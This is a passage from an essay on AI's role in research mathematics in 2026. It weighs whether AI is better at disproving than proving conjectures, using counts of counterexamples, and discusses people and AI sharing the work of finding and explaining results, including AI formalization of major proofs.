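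Nguyen works for one of the companies that the declaration criticizes, but his point about the classification of the finite simple groups is sound. It does less to address the medallists' main worry, because the people who classified the groups learned a great deal while doing it, and the village of interpreters that Nguyen has in mind would have to start without such people.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was impatient with the angriest critics. After the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) imagines the English mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of unexplained identities. The comparison fits Rybin's network fairly well, since it was also correct and came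 without an explanation. But Aaronson also wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better, and he wants human understanding to stay at the centre of the subject.

### Whether AI is better at disproving than at proving

Many people concluded in July that AI was better at disproving conjectures than at proving them. AI models had refuted Erdős's conjecture in May, and then answered Grothendieck's question and disproved the Jacobian conjecture, Goemans's conjecture and Hempstead's within a few weeks. In an article, Kevin Buzzard recalls telling another mathematician that machines seemed to be getting very good at finding counterexamples. He suggested next trying the Hodge conjecture, which carries a million-dollar prize.

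The idea is plausible because a model can try thousands of candidates and throw away the failures, and a counterexample is often easy to check. But even in July there was evidence against it, since the result Howlett had reported a week before Rybin's post, on the cycle double cover conjecture, was a proof.

By December there were enough results to count. djbinder looked at the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Leech and colleagues classified the results in OpenAI's October release.

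| Results | Who solved them | Share that are counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 300 most-mentioned problems, recent AI results (djbinder) | AI | About a fifth |
| 300 most-mentioned problems, past decade (djbinder) | People | About a quarter |
| OpenAI's October release (Leech and colleagues) | AI | 78 of 372, or 21 per cent |

The two AI figures agree closely, although they probably overlap, because the October release included many well-known problems. On this evidence, AI does not mainly find counterexamples. If anything, counterexamples make up a slightly smaller share of AI's work than of human work, though the difference may not be meaningful.

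This refutes the crude form of the July claim, but a more careful version could still be true: the model may be better at disproving false conjectures than at proving true ones. Suppose a list contains 10 false conjectures and 90 true ones, and a model refutes 5 of the false ones and proves 20 of the true ones. Counterexamples are then a fifth of its results, as in djbinder's count, yet the model has settled half of the false conjectures and less than a quarter of the true ones. Ruling this out would require knowing how many open conjectures are false, and nobody does. OpenAI's model got results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, and the other 3,600 or so could be true or false in any proportion.

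The share of counterexamples also depends on the definitions used. Of the 372 October results, 63 per cent, or about 234, solve their problem fully. The 78 counterexamples are a fifth of all the results, but they would be a third of the full solutions if each of them solved its problem fully. A disproof also does not have to be a single counterexample. The long refutation of Erdős's conjecture, for example, is more like a proof than like Rybin's network.

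Small counterexamples probably seemed so typical of AI in July because they were easy to report. A seven-vertex network fits in an X post, but a proof does not. The biggest AI result since then, however, was a proof, on the Riemann hypothesis.

### Finding and explaining

The work of Ge and colleagues looks like a good model for dividing labour between people and AI, because each did something the other had not managed. AI found a counterexample, four researchers in Hong Kong and Beijing worked out why it works, and AI then used their theory to find counterexamples built on 93 other tree shapes.

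Ge and colleagues ask how people can turn an object that AI produced into general knowledge, and their paper is a decent answer. The Fields medallists want mathematicians to do roughly this kind of work.

The model had already done some of the explaining before Ge and colleagues began. In the July chat, it worked out the conditions for symmetric counterexamples on its network. Ge and colleagues went much further, asking why this arrangement of arcs works and whether others do. There is no obvious reason why a model could not generate and answer the same questions.

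AI has also made quick progress on other tasks that seemed safe for people. Translating ordinary proofs into code that a proof assistant can check used to take experts years. In May, Meta published an attempt to have AI do this for 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that AI agents at Anthropic translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and could do it in 30 hours by 9 November. The start-up Axiom Math then did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, Nguyen's example of a proof too big for one person, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Only a month earlier, Etingof and Gerovitch had listed repairing and formalizing the literature among the tasks mathematicians could do with AI's help.

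AI may take over explanation too. The mathematics in the paper by Ge and colleagues is elementary compared with what AI proved that autumn. But proving and explaining are different skills, as the 17 million lines of code behind the Riemann hypothesis illustrate. Somebody could test whether AI can explain the result by giving a current model Rybin's network, without access to anything written about it since, and asking why it works and where else the conjecture fails. Ge and colleagues report a run without the theory, but it does not settle the question because they asked the model for a new network, not an explanation.

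My guess would be that such a test succeeds soon, if it would not succeed already.

Even then, people would still face the choice Aaronson describes, between keeping human understanding at the centre of mathematics and letting AI models do the understanding and applying as well. Peter Scholze, one of the 25 medallists, had already said, in welcoming the Leiden Declaration, that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. If he is right, somebody has to read and absorb the explanation of Rybin's network, whether four researchers or a model wrote it. That work is closer to studying and teaching than to what universities have usually hired research mathematicians to do, so the young people who answered the MIT survey have good reason to wonder who will pay them for it.
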